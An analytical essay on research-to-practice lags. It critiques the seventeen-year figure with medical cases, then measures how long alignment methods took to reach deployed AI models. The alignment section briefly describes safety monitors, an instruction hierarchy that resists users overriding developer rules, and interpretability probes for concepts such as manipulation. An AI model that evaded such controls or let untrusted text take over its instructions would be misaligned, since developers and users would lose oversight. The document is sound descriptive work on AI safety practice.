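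| HPV vaccination | 2002 | 2006 | 2016 | 4 years | 10 years | 14 years |

HPV is the human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical and other cancers. The five lags average 15.4 years, split almost evenly between the wait for a guideline and the wait after it. The practices varied a lot, though. One had a guideline within three years, and another reached half of patients four years before it had one. In 1992, the first year with data, American doctors were already advising 51.2 per cent of the smokers they saw to quit, so the true lag for that practice could be shorter than 13 years.

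Khan and colleagues interpret their result as a small improvement on seventeen years, but the seventeen includes about a year at the journal before publication, which their count leaves out. Balas and Boren estimated 15.6 years from publication to use in half of patients, so the comparable lag has not changed. If both sets of lags are averaged in the same way, the cancer practices would look about five years faster, because the mean of Balas and Boren's nine lags is 20.2 years. However, that mean depends partly on poor projections, such as 45 years for thrombolytic drugs.

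Two practices appear in both studies, and they show how the choice of landmark changes the measured lag. For mammography, Balas and Boren's line reaches half of women in 1992, the same year that Khan and colleagues found in the survey data. But Balas and Boren started from a 1982 report and got a lag of 10.7 years, while Khan's team started from a 1971 trial and got 21. For the faecal occult blood test, Balas and Boren had the earlier starting date, 1986 rather than 1993, so reaching the halfway mark in 2008 would give a lag of 22 years from their date and 15 from Khan's.

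The 1993 bowel cancer trial tested only the occult blood test, but the people counted in 2008 had had either that test or one of two camera examinations of the bowel, so many of them may never have had the test the trial supported. The national rate also averages over large differences between groups. Non-Hispanic white Americans reached a rate of 50% in 2005, Black Americans in 2008 and Hispanic Americans in 2018, which gives lags of 12, 15 and 25 years from the same trial.

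The average of 15 years depends on which data are used for the HPV test. An earlier poster of the study, held by George Washington University, covers the same five practices and reports an average of 17 years. The team then had figures from a registry in New Mexico, where 19.1 per cent of women were having both tests in 2012, and projected that use would reach half in 2022, a lag of 23 years. For the published version they used studies from Minnesota and Maryland, where use passed half in 2013, which cut the lag to 14 years. This change accounts for almost the whole fall in the average from 17 to 15.

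The newer number may not be better for the country as a whole. In a national survey in 2015, 81 per cent of women had had a recent smear test. A third of those, or about 27 per cent of all women, reported an HPV test with it, although 17 per cent did not know whether they had had one. If the survey is roughly right, the practice was still a censored case in 2015, with a lag of more than 16 years. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the true national rate may differ from theirs.

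HPV vaccination coverage among adolescents passed half in 2016, reaching 50.4 per cent. The recommended course fell from three doses to two that year, so some of the final rise may come from a change in what counted as vaccinated.

Khan and colleagues left out lung cancer screening, partly because the guidelines were recent and fewer than 5 per cent of eligible people seemed to be getting it. Including it would lengthen the average by an unknown amount. They also had to leave out cancer treatments, because evidence and guidelines changed so quickly that each treatment was replaced by the next before anybody could track its uptake. The 15 years is therefore an average for prevention and screening practices that stayed in the guidelines long enough to reach half of people.

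### Hong Kong's case studies

The Hong Kong figures come from an official exercise in which expert panels grade the research of the city's publicly funded universities. The 2020 exercise was the first to include case studies of research that had made a difference outside the university. Vertigo Ventures measured the time from the underlying research to its effects in the 264 case studies that earned one of the top two grades.

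Phipps reports average lags of 12.23 years in clinical medicine, 19 in dentistry, 13.86 in nursing and related professions and 11 in Chinese medicine. The mean of these four figures is 14 years, which Phipps calls close to seventeen, but not quite there. It weights each field equally, regardless of how many case studies the field had.

Universities had good reason to submit only successes, so research that changed nothing was never among the case studies. In the talk *Hong Kong RAE 2020*, Yip (2019), the head of a health department, describes how one unit prepared five case studies with help from external consultants and a retired professor. He says evidence for the claimed impact was hard to collect, which would also favour effects that leave good records. Times Higher Education's *How the University Grants Committee is building faith in research* reports that universities submitted 345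 case studies, so the 264 leave out 81 that the panels rated lower.

The rules also limited the lags to about 20 years. According to Yip, the underlying research had to date from between January 2000 and September 2019, and the assessment covered the six years from October 2013. Dentistry's average of 19 years is close to the limit, which suggests that a longer window would have produced a longer average. Morris and colleagues had wondered whether incomplete records put a ceiling on measured lags, and in Hong Kong the rules of the exercise imposed one.

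The averages for other subjects make it doubtful that these numbers measure the speed of a process. Philosophy averaged 16.5 years, longer than clinical medicine, while planning and surveying averaged 7. Philosophers and doctors can both choose which old paper to credit for a recent effect, so the measured lag may partly reflect that choice.

### COVID-19 vaccines and dexamethasone

In 2020 Hanney and colleagues asked why a COVID-19 vaccine might take 17 months rather than 17 years. Britain's regulator authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January. Hospitals began giving it on 8 December, and a journal published the full report of its main trial on 10 December. By 20 March 2021 half of UK adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

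Measured as Balas and Boren did, from the published trial to use by half of eligible people, the lag was about three months. But the vaccine carries messenger RNA (mRNA), which cells use as instructions for making a protein, and scientists had been working on such vaccines for decades.

| Start point | End point | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Injected mRNA makes mice produce a protein, 1990 | UK authorisation, December 2020 | 30 years |
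| Chemical change that stops mRNA from causing inflammation, 2005 | UK authorisation, December 2020 | 15 years |
| Publication of the virus's genome, January 2020 | UK authorisation, December 2020 | Under 11 months |
| Trial report, December 2020 | First dose for half of UK adults, March 2021 | About 3 months |

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues might have measured the vaccine's lag from 1990, which would make it a little longer than the median for their treatments. The emergency shortened the later part of the path. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped the phases of their trials, and regulators examined data as they arrived. Trials were also faster because so many people were catching the virus in 2020 that a difference could show within months, whereas a mammography trial has to wait years for enough deaths from breast cancer.

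Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had prescribed for other conditions since about 1960, moved from result to policy even faster. The RECOVERY trial, run by the University of Oxford in British hospitals, began recruiting in March 2020. On 16 June its leaders announced that the drug cut deaths by about a third among COVID-19 patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those receiving oxygen. The National Health Service approved its use the same day, and the journal report followed in July, so the lag from publication to policy was negative.

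This lag is so short because it is measured from the trial result, when dexamethasone was sixty years old. Hospitals already stocked the drug and knew how to give it, and the trial had taken place in the hospitals that would use it.

### What separates fast cases from slow ones

In these studies, practices tended to spread quickly when the people and supplies they needed were already in place. In the British case studies, the two drugs had no gap between the first policy and the roll-out, and aneurysm screening had a one-year gap. Cognitive behavioural therapy took ten years for depression and eight for schizophrenia. Hanney and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of trained therapists, which the government tried to relieve by paying to train more. Dexamethasone also fits this pattern.

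Regulators and guideline bodies can also shorten particular steps. The US Food and Drug Administration let companies apply for approval of AIDS drugs before finishing large trials, and those drugs had the shortest Phase III and overall development times. When a trial of amlodipine stopped early because more patients were dying in the comparison group, the researchers published quickly and NICE brought forward the revision of its guideline. In Japan, drug approval lags fell after the government changed its policy to speed up approvals.

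The evidence that a determined sponsor makes a difference is weaker. The company behind olanzapine planned a worldwide application for approval as soon as it knew its large trials had succeeded, and one research team pushed aneurysm screening through the trials and the policy process. But Hanney's team looked only at interventions that succeeded, and unsuccessful ones may have had equally determined sponsors.

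Khan and colleagues suggest that newer practices spread faster because of recent investment in putting evidence into use, and they cite HPV vaccination and the HPV test. Their data give this little support. The two HPV practices each took 14 years, while doctors' advice to smokers took at most 13 years from 1979, without any guideline. Only mammography, at 21 years, was clearly slower, and it would have been the fastest of the five using Balas and Boren's landmark.

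The fast cases may also have slowed others down. Hanney and colleagues suggest that some lags may come partly from queues for resources, such as those needed to carry out research or get a regulator's approval. Moving one treatment to the front of a queue makes the others wait longer, so an emergency vaccine can arrive in eleven months without any change in the average lag.

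## Why does the figure persist, and should it be dropped?

Many writers still quote seventeen years, even though measured lags vary widely. The figure is alarming and easy to state, and it helps people seeking funding to get research into practice sooner. Nobody seems to have surveyed those who cite it, so their motives can only be inferred from the context of each citation.

### From one article to a headline

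The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, gave the figure official backing in 2001. Its report *Crossing the Quality Chasm* cites Balas and Boren twice, for two different figures. The executive summary gives an average of about 17 years for knowledge from randomised trials to enter practice. The sixth chapter gives 15 to 20 years from discovery, a range that does not appear in Balas and Boren's text. The executive summary is closer to their calculation, which starts from trials.

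Both passages lead to the same request for resources. The committee wanted the US health secretary to set up a permanent programme to make evidence more useful to clinicians and patients, through reviews, guidelines and software that helps doctors make decisions.

Some later writers credited the Institute of Medicine instead of the two researchers. In March 2013 the patient advocate e-Patient Dave, in *17 years for new medical practices to be adopted*, traced the statistic to the 2000 article but described it as an Institute of Medicine paper, although its publisher was Schattauer, a German firm. A reader then sent him an article that credited the 17 years to a 2003 Institute of Medicine report and a 2001 paper by Balas. He looked up the 2001 paper and found that it referred back to the 2000 article. The 2003 report probably repeated the same estimate, since the Institute had already used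 it in 2001.

Funders and professional groups have also used the seventeen-year figure. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a public funder, mentions it on its *Implementation Science Chairs* page alongside the $5 million it is investing in five research posts. Spine-care specialists used it in *SPINE20 recommendations 2021*, an appeal to the G20 governments.

In April 2023 the seventeen-year figure appeared in a headline in *JAMA*, one of the best-known medical journals. *It Takes an Average of 17 Years for Evidence To Change Practice* (Rubin, 2023) reported on implementation science, the study of how to get proven practices into routine use. Bellard had worked in healthcare for over forty years before first hearing of the field through Rubin's article (*Implementation May Be a Science, But, Alas, Medicine Remains an Art*).

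The figure has changed as it has been repeated. A systematic review, *Supporting translation of research evidence into practice*, claims that "a study over a period of 17 years" found that only 14 per cent of clinical research entered routine practice. No such study took place, and the review seems to have combined the separate estimates of 17 years and 14 per cent.

### What people cite the article for

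Thomson and colleagues retrieved the 135 English-language articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited Balas and Boren, and sorted them by the point the citation supported. Of these, 77 (57 per cent) cited the article for the seventeen-year figure, 28 for the general claim that implementation takes too long, and 30 for something else.

If the same shares held for all 2,237 citations that Thomson's team found in PubMed, about 1,300 articles would quote the seventeen-year figure. The true number is probably higher, because this count misses articles that cite only the Institute of Medicine or *JAMA* for the figure.

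Thomson and colleagues want writers to stop quoting the figure, but they mistake it for an average of several studies. This makes it look better supported than it is, because the figure is a sum of times for separate steps, and several studies that each timed the whole process would be much stronger evidence.

### Why do writers keep quoting it?

The best-documented reason the figure persists is that it helps to justify implementation science and its funding. Thomson and colleagues have often seen funders, research teams and health-system teams in Alberta use it to explain why they need implementation science. Proctor, Ramsey and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, call the seventeen-year span "a unifying challenge" for the field. Kilbourne, Glasgow and Chambers (2020), in *What Can Implementation Science Do for You?*, report that US federal agencies had substantially increased funding opportunities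 for such work over the previous ten years.

The figure may have helped to bring in that money, but this is conjecture. Agencies had other evidence that patients were missing out on good care, and they might have funded the field without it.

The Institute of Medicine's authority probably also helped the figure persist. The Institute used the figure, and e-Patient Dave believed it had published the original. But the articles that Thomson's team counted all cited Balas and Boren directly, and nobody knows how many of their writers first saw the number in the Institute's report.

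Some of the early misquotation may have happened because the original article was hard to get. In 2013 E-Patient Dave couldn't find the full text online and relied on a scan that somebody emailed him, though that is one person's experience. The medical publisher Thieme now has the article on its website, but easier access does not seem to be enough to prevent mistakes, since Thomson's team describe the article in detail and still misread it.

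No other number has replaced the seventeen-year figure. Writers mostly cite Khan and colleagues' average of 15 years for five cancer practices alongside it. *So what?* (Brownson, Iwelunmor and colleagues, 2025) cites seventeen years and then fifteen, and WashU's news item about the paper combines them into "15-17 years". Enola Proctor, who led the work on *FAST*, put both numbers on one slide in a talk of the same name (Proctor, 2022).

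The figure is hard to replace partly because a single substitute would need a start point and an end point that suit every kind of practice. *Applying concepts from “rapid” and “agile” implementation to advance implementation research* acknowledges that accurate measurement is hard because interventions vary so much, then notes the widespread agreement that the process takes too long. People who already agree on that may feel little need for a better number, although this too is a guess.

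### Should writers stop using it?

Thomson and colleagues argue for dropping the figure partly because it predates the iPhone, Facebook and the main frameworks that implementation scientists now use. However, three of Khan's five cancer practices reached half of eligible people in 2008 or later, and the average lag for the five was about the same as Balas and Boren's estimate for the same interval. The estimate's age is a good reason to measure the lag again, but it is not evidence that the lag has changed.

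They also ask whether implementation science is closing the gap if people still routinely cite the figure after 25 years. The citations can't show whether it is, because writers who copy an old number would copy it whether the true lag was now five years or thirty.

The misreadings are a better reason to drop the figure, especially the common mistake of counting the years from discovery. The figure also averages very different cases, so a hospital can learn little from it about any one practice.

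Thomson and colleagues suggest replacing the seventeen-year figure with a quotation from Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on everyone's right to share in scientific advancement. The article gives a reason to care about uptake but doesn't show how slow it is. A health service deciding whether to speed up its guidelines or train more therapists would still need to know how long each stage takes.

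Defenders of the figure can point to real harm from delay. Brownson and colleagues cite estimates that wider use of ten proven measures, including vitamin A supplements and hand washing, could prevent about 75,000 child deaths in five East African countries. In her talk, Proctor gave projections that delaying COVID-19 restrictions in 2020 by one week would have raised deaths from 482 to 1,304, and by two weeks to 3,292. Those numbers apply only to a growing epidemic, in which each week of delay adds more deaths than the one before.

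The National Academies report gives an example closer to Balas and Boren's own procedures. Researchers who pooled 33 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks found that the combined results had been statistically significant by 1973, but some textbooks in the early 1990s still described the treatment as unproven. They pooled the trials in hindsight, with a method few doctors knew in 1973, so not all of the gap can fairly count as neglect. Patients still went without an effective drug they could have received.

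None of these examples depends on the number seventeen, so writers could drop it without weakening the case for urgency. If they want a number, they can give one with its start point, end point and sample, such as the average of 15 years that five cancer practices took to go from a landmark study to use by half of eligible Americans. They can also fairly quote seventeen years as Balas and Boren's estimate for nine procedures in the 1990s, but should not use it as a general measure of how fast research reaches practice today.

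### Is faster always better?

People who quote the figure usually assume that seventeen years is too long. Thomson and colleagues reply that nobody has established how long the process ought to take. In 2022, Proctor and her colleagues published *FAST*, a framework meant to start that research. Their definition, quoted in *Enhancing Impact*, measures implementation speed from a recommendation based on synthesised evidence, such as a guideline, to the point when the evidence is identifiably in use.

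That interval is much shorter than the one from "discovery" to application that the *FAST* paper starts from. For eye examinations in commercial HMOs, it would cut the lag from 20 years to 13. The advantage is that time spent testing a treatment would no longer count as delay. The drawback is that guideline writers could take ten years to produce their guidance without affecting the measured lag.

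In Proctor's talk, four groups of factors affect speed:

- **The innovation:** whether it is clearly better than current care, how hard it is to learn, what it costs and how certain the evidence is.
- **The adopters:** how much risk they tolerate and whether they have the training.
- **The context:** whether users want the innovation, and whether there is an emergency or a legal mandate.
- **The implementation strategy:** for example, how long the training takes.

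The framework helps explain why some practices spread faster than others. *Disproportionate pace of evidence-based care implementation in pediatric-onset multiple sclerosis* uses it to compare drugs for children with the disease and practices that help them move to adult clinics, because the two have come into use at very different speeds. It does not establish how fast either should spread. Proctor's slides leave open whether adoption can be "too fast" and whether quick changes last.

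Ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, shows why that matters. Some doctors prescribed it for COVID-19 before good trials had reported, and large trials later found that it did not keep patients out of hospital. On most of Proctor's factors it resembled dexamethasone, the steroid that British hospitals adopted within a day of the trial result. Both were cheap, familiar drugs in an emergency, and doctors needed no training to prescribe them. The important difference was that the evidence for dexamethasone was more certain. Conditions that help effective treatments spread quickly can also help ineffective ones spread.

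A simple calculation shows when it is worth acting before a trial reports. Suppose that a treatment has a probability *p* of working. If it works, it saves *B* lives a year, and if it doesn't, it costs *H* lives a year. The trial will report in *T* years. If doctors adopt the treatment now and the trial shows that it fails, they take a further *D* years to stop using it. If they wait and it succeeds, they adopt it at once. Adopting now saves more lives on average if:

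*p* × *B* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *H* × (*T* + *D*)

The table gives the lowest probability of success that justifies adopting now when the trial will take two years.

| Years to abandon a failed treatment | Benefit equals harm (*B* = *H*) | Benefit is five times the harm (*B* = 5*H*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 67% | 29% |
| 10 | 86% | 55% |
| 25 | 93% | 73% |

When a treatment's possible benefit equals its possible harm, an even chance of success is enough to justify starting it if doctors can drop it immediately when it fails. If they take ten years to stop, they should be 86 per cent sure before they start. Doctors can be slow to give up a treatment. They gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients for 25 years without evidence that it helped. The calculation leaves out the possibility that early use makes a trial harder to run, which would favour waiting. It also assumes that doctors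 adopt a proven treatment at once. If they usually take years to do so, the case for starting early is stronger.

The right-hand column is closer to the position of people with AIDS before there were effective drugs. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney and colleagues describe the US regulator's early acceptance of applications for AIDS drugs as a different balance of benefit and risk, adopted partly because patients demanded it. A patient who will probably die without treatment can reasonably accept more uncertainty than a healthy person offered a screening test.

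Withdrawing failed treatments sooner also makes it safer to adopt new ones early. Ramsey, Proctor and colleagues (2019), in *Designing for Accelerated Translation (DART) of emerging innovations in health*, propose testing promising innovations repeatedly in practice. Proctor's talk includes their argument that people can act on much evidence while uncertainty is still moderately high, provided they re-examine it often. In the calculation, frequent re-examination shortens *D*. Most advocates of speed accept that there are limits. Brownson and colleagues say that speed may be unwarranted when the evidence is still developing or nobody has thoroughly tested a treatment's safety, and Launch and Scale Speedometer's *A User Guide* (2023) warns that fast is not necessarily better.

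Some delays are useful even after the evidence is settled. Thomson and colleagues argue that a "strategic delay" can give people time to adapt a practice, and that building trust and finding local champions take time. Proctor's talk gives the example of a provincial health department that wanted churches to promote vaccination. Between July and December 2021, a liaison officer was to try to hold two to four conversations with each of 30 pastors, partly to assure them that the vaccine contained no fetal cells. Without these conversations, the department could have started its campaign sooner, but if the pastors' congregations distrusted the vaccine, it might have taken longer to reach half of them.

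## How long have alignment methods taken to reach deployed AI models?

Four well-known alignment methods, techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend, each reached a released model within about four months of the first public paper on the method. OpenAI was already using one of the four before it published the paper. A fifth method, learning from human preferences, took four years and seven months. Debate, a method proposed in 2018, was apparently still at the planning stage seven years later.

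Nobody surveys AI companies as NCQA surveys health plans, so these dates come from papers, release announcements and *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe a model's safety tests. The lag is measured from the first public paper to two end points. The first is documented use in a released model. The second, which corresponds to use in half of patients, is documented use by at least half of a named set of developers. A convenient set is the five whose documents *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares: Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. For this set, the second end point is documented use by three developers.

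| Method | First public paper | First documented use in a released model | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | InstructGPT (OpenAI), January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Claude (Anthropic), March 2023 | 3 months |
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI), July 2024 | 3 months |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI), September 2024 | −3 months |
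| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), May 2025 | About 4 months |
| Interpretability in pre-release tests | 2020 or 2023, depending on the paper chosen | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), September 2025 | 2 to 5½ years |
| Debate | May 2018 | Apparently still a proposal in May 2025 | More than 7 years |

The median lag for the seven methods is four months, whichever paper one counts as the start of interpretability. Because the methods are few and very different, the spread of their lags is more informative than the median.

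### Learning from human preferences

In this method, people compare pairs of a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used it to teach software to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the software's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some complex new behaviours.

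OpenAI applied the method to its text-generating model GPT-3. It had people write examples of good answers and rank several of the model's outputs. It then trained a second model to predict the rankings and used those predictions as the reward for further training of GPT-3. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that the resulting InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. It called this the first application of its alignment research to its product.

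The true date of first use may be earlier. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that the InstructGPT models had been in beta on the API for more than a year, and a footnote mentions an earlier version deployed in January 2021. Counting that version would cut the lag to three years and seven months. But according to a footnote in the full paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the earlier versions had learned only from people's demonstrations, not from comparisons, which are the point of the method. The first model trained on comparisons probably reached customers in 2021, but neither document gives a date.

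The start point makes an even larger difference.

| Start point | Time lag to January 2022 |
|---|---|
| Atari games and simulated robots, June 2017 | 4 years 7 months |
| A language model that writes summaries, September 2020 | 1 year 4 months |
| The full InstructGPT paper, March 2022 | About −1 month |

The 2017 paper resembles a laboratory finding more than a landmark trial, since the Atari-playing systems it described were not commercial products. OpenAI had no commercial language model on which to use the method until it opened its API in June 2020, about three years into the four-and-a-half-year lag. The British lag for olanzapine included a similar wait for NICE to be established.

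### Four methods that took months

Constitutional AI trains a model with feedback from an AI system that judges answers against a written list of principles. The model first criticises and revises its own answers, then learns from the AI system's choice of the less harmful of two answers. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described the method in December 2022 (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). On 14 March 2023, Anthropic offered its assistant Claude to the public after a few months of private testing with firms such as Notion and Quora (*Introducing Claude*, 2023).

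That announcement does not name the method. Anthropic first described Claude as trained with Constitutional AI eight weeks later, in *Claude's Constitution* (2023), so the three-month lag relies on a document published after the release. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it first began training Claude models this way in 2023, which would put first use after the paper, although the private testing might suggest that Anthropic was using the method before it published the paper.

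The instruction hierarchy trains a model to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict, for example by keeping a developer's rules when a user tries to cancel them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so untrusted text can take control. Of the seven methods, this one has the clearest deployment date. In *GPT‑4o mini* (18 July 2024), OpenAI called that model, as offered through the API, the first to apply the method.

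Constitutional classifiers are separate programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It published the method at the end of January 2025 and deployed it with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as the first model released under a stricter set of company safeguards. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates that announcement to 22 May.

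Anthropic had a reason to hurry because its own policy required stronger protections once a model passed certain capability thresholds, or once the company could no longer show that the model was far enough below them. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but had expected since its previous model that it might soon have to introduce them. Few of the medical cases involved a similar requirement. Hospitals in 1981, for example, had no deadline for offering eye examinations.

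Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its developer's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI explained the method in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a post of 20 December, and said it had already used the method on its o-series, models trained to work through a problem before replying. The first of these had come out on 12 September. In the system card of that date, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the models could "reason about our safety policies in context", but did not name the training method.

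Later documents differ on whether they name the method. In a PDF of the card dated 5 December, OpenAI (2024) repeated the sentence without naming it. The web version of the card, which carries the same date, names deliberative alignment (OpenAI, 2024), perhaps because somebody edited the page later. OpenAI (2025) named it again in the o3-mini card on 31 January. The lag is therefore −3 months if a description of the behaviour counts as documentation, zero if the company has to name the method, and about six weeks if the name has to appear in a system card with a reliable date.

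### Interpretability and debate

Interpretability methods examine a model's internal activity, rather than its answers, to work out what it is doing. Developers can use these methods to inspect a finished model as well as for research. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that its evaluation tools included some from this field "for the first time". *White-Box Interpretability*, an outsider's summary of the methods Anthropic applied to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, suggests that the company continued to use such tools. It lists one that breaks the model's activity into recognisable concepts, such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

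Interpretability has no obvious landmark study. In March 2020, Chris Olah and others published an influential essay on tracing circuits inside image-recognition networks. Measured from that essay, the lag is five and a half years. Measured from Anthropic's October 2023 paper on extracting recognisable concepts from a small language model, it is two years. Neither paper was about checking a model before release, so someone could reasonably argue for a later start and a much shorter lag.

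In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges which is right, on the theory that a false claim is easier to catch when a capable opponent attacks it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025, outlines how a developer might one day use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The argument was still a sketch, which is good but indirect evidence that no developer was then relying on debate in a released model. If none was, debate was a censored case in May 2025, with a lag of more than seven years.

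Debate is one proposal for scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. A looser definition would time scalable oversight as a whole. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic cites the 2018 debate paper among earlier proposals of this kind and describes Constitutional AI as a successful example. By that definition, the general idea took about five years to reach a product, and debate is a version of it that nobody had yet shipped. Medical researchers face the same choice between timing a drug and timing its whole class, but drugs, unlike alignment methods, have agreed names.

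Recent methods can't yet add long lags to the data, because too little time has passed since they were introduced. Inoculation prompting, in which developers deliberately ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't adopt it as a general habit, dates from October 2025. A year later, it had either reached deployed models in under twelve months or not yet reached them.

### When did other companies follow?

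In every case with a documented use, the first company to use the method had helped to develop it. OpenAI's product team could ask colleagues who had helped to develop the method, whereas a hospital that adopts a drug after somebody else's trial has to find the result, believe it and work out how to apply it. The lag before a second company uses a method is therefore closer to what Balas and Boren were trying to measure.

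Anthropic was probably the second of the five companies to deploy a model trained on human preferences, when it released Claude 14 months after InstructGPT became OpenAI's default. Anthropic had paid contractors to choose the better of two responses, and Constitutional AI only partly replaced that kind of training, so Claude almost certainly learned from human comparisons too. Meta followed in July 2023 with Llama 2, whose chat models it had trained on human preferences. The halfway mark therefore came no later than July 2023, six years and one month after the first paper but only 18 months after OpenAI's announcement.

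Anthropic had a direct connection to the 2017 paper, because Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote it at OpenAI before helping to found the company. Three of their co-authors were at DeepMind, so Google had a direct connection too. Of the companies known to have reached the halfway mark by July 2023, only Meta had neither a founder who co-wrote the paper nor a co-author on staff when it was published.

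Constitutional AI reached a second company in about a year. Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023 and said the method had partly inspired their safety training. In that training, a model revised its answers and chose between candidate answers using the wording of Google's content policies. Whether this counts as adoption is a matter of judgement. Adoption is usually easier to determine in medicine, for example by checking whether a patient has received a vaccine.

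The other methods are harder to trace across companies because each developer uses its own names for its training. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it now uses its constitution at several stages of training. That could count as the 2022 method, a descendant of it, or something closer to OpenAI's practice of teaching a model its rules directly.

### What companies disclose, and when

A company can work on a method for a long time before anybody outside hears of it. The measured lag then has three parts:

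Measured lag = time from working method to first use + delay in documenting the use − delay in publishing the method

A measured lag of −3 months could mean that a company used a method 12 months after getting it to work and published it after 15, or that it used the method after one month and published it after four. The negative lag for deliberative alignment therefore shows that OpenAI published the method after deploying it, but not how long the method took to reach a product. Late publication makes lags look shorter, late documentation of a method's use makes them look longer, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

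Model documentation is patchy. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined 100 model cards (short documents that describe a model) and found that technical categories were present more than 90 per cent of the time, while safety-critical ones were often present less than half the time. It also found that, among the leading developers, OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety evaluation, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole, including interpretability studies. Every first use in the table above belongs to one of these two companies, which may be because they adopted methods fastest, but may also be because they kept the best records.

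A company's silence about a method is therefore weak evidence that the company isn't using it. A count based on public documents will tend to put the halfway date too late, and some methods that look censored may already be in use in products.

The companies also largely chose which methods are on the list. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's general research on generative AI has more citations than that of the top four academic institutions combined, and argues that business incentives increasingly shape what the leading companies study. Companies have little reason to publish methods they tried and abandoned, so those methods have no start point from which to measure a lag. Balas and Boren's nine procedures had a similar bias, since all had already won official approval. Ioannidis avoided this bias by starting from a list of promises, but nobody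 appears to have drawn up such a list for alignment.

### What does "use" tell us?

Evidence that a method was used on a model does not show how much of the model's behaviour the method explains. InstructGPT is the easiest case to judge because its developers compared it with GPT-3 models of the same architecture that had not had the extra training. The difference can therefore fairly be attributed to the method as a whole, including the demonstrations. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also made up facts less often. The rate at which it produced sexual or violent content or denigrated protected groups did not improve significantly, although it was already low. The models that customers received were trained by a slightly different process from the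 one in the paper.

The effect of deliberative alignment is harder to isolate. OpenAI reported that o1 did far better than GPT-4o on a range of safety tests, but o1 was also trained to reason at length before answering, which might have helped on its own. For GPT-4o mini, OpenAI listed the instruction hierarchy alongside filtered training data and learning from human preferences, and gave no separate figure for any of them.

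For the hierarchy, OpenAI later published something closer to a controlled comparison, using GPT-5 mini before and after additional training in it.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between system and user instructions | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflict between developer and user instructions | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflict between system and developer instructions | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Share of chats won against o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
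| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The first two gains are large. The results in the last two rows got worse, although OpenAI placed them under a heading that claims no loss of capability. GPT-5 mini had probably already had some training of this kind, in which case the table shows the effect of adding more.

Losses like these can slow uptake. In 2022 OpenAI used the term "alignment tax" for the harm that alignment training can do to a model's other abilities, and observed that developers are less likely to adopt techniques that make models worse at things people care about. It reduced this harm in InstructGPT by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back into training. The other quickly adopted methods also had commercial advantages. Anthropic reported that Constitutional AI made its model both more helpful and less harmful than training on human feedback did, and OpenAI reported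 that o1 refused fewer innocent requests while resisting more malicious ones. Because all four methods either improved the product or did it little harm, their short lags are poor evidence of how quickly developers would adopt a method that made a model slower or less popular.

A developer may also use a method narrowly. Anthropic's classifiers covered only weapons capable of mass casualties, and OpenAI's July 2024 statement about the instruction hierarchy covered one small model in the API. Counting the developers that use a method treats each of these as full adoption, like counting a hospital as a user of beta blockers because one ward prescribes them.

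### Has anyone else measured these lags?

There seems to be no published study of how long AI developers take to adopt alignment methods, and nobody seems to have applied the seventeen-year figure to them in print, though a short search could easily miss either. The closest work measures other delays. *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026), a self-published working paper, examines the time between the first documented failures of AI systems and the regulations that address them. It leaves out the time when a company knows of a failure but has not disclosed it, and the record of alignment methods has the same gap.

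*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far academic evaluations trail the best available models. It found that the median paper tested models about 10 points below the leader on an index of overall capability, yet just over half of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. This matters for dating when a safety method reached deployment, because a paper that reports how well the method works may describe models that companies have already replaced.

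After the first documented use of a method, a company may take more time to extend it to the rest of its systems. The first-use dates for the seven methods do not include this delay.

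## How should a forecaster of alignment uptake use this evidence?

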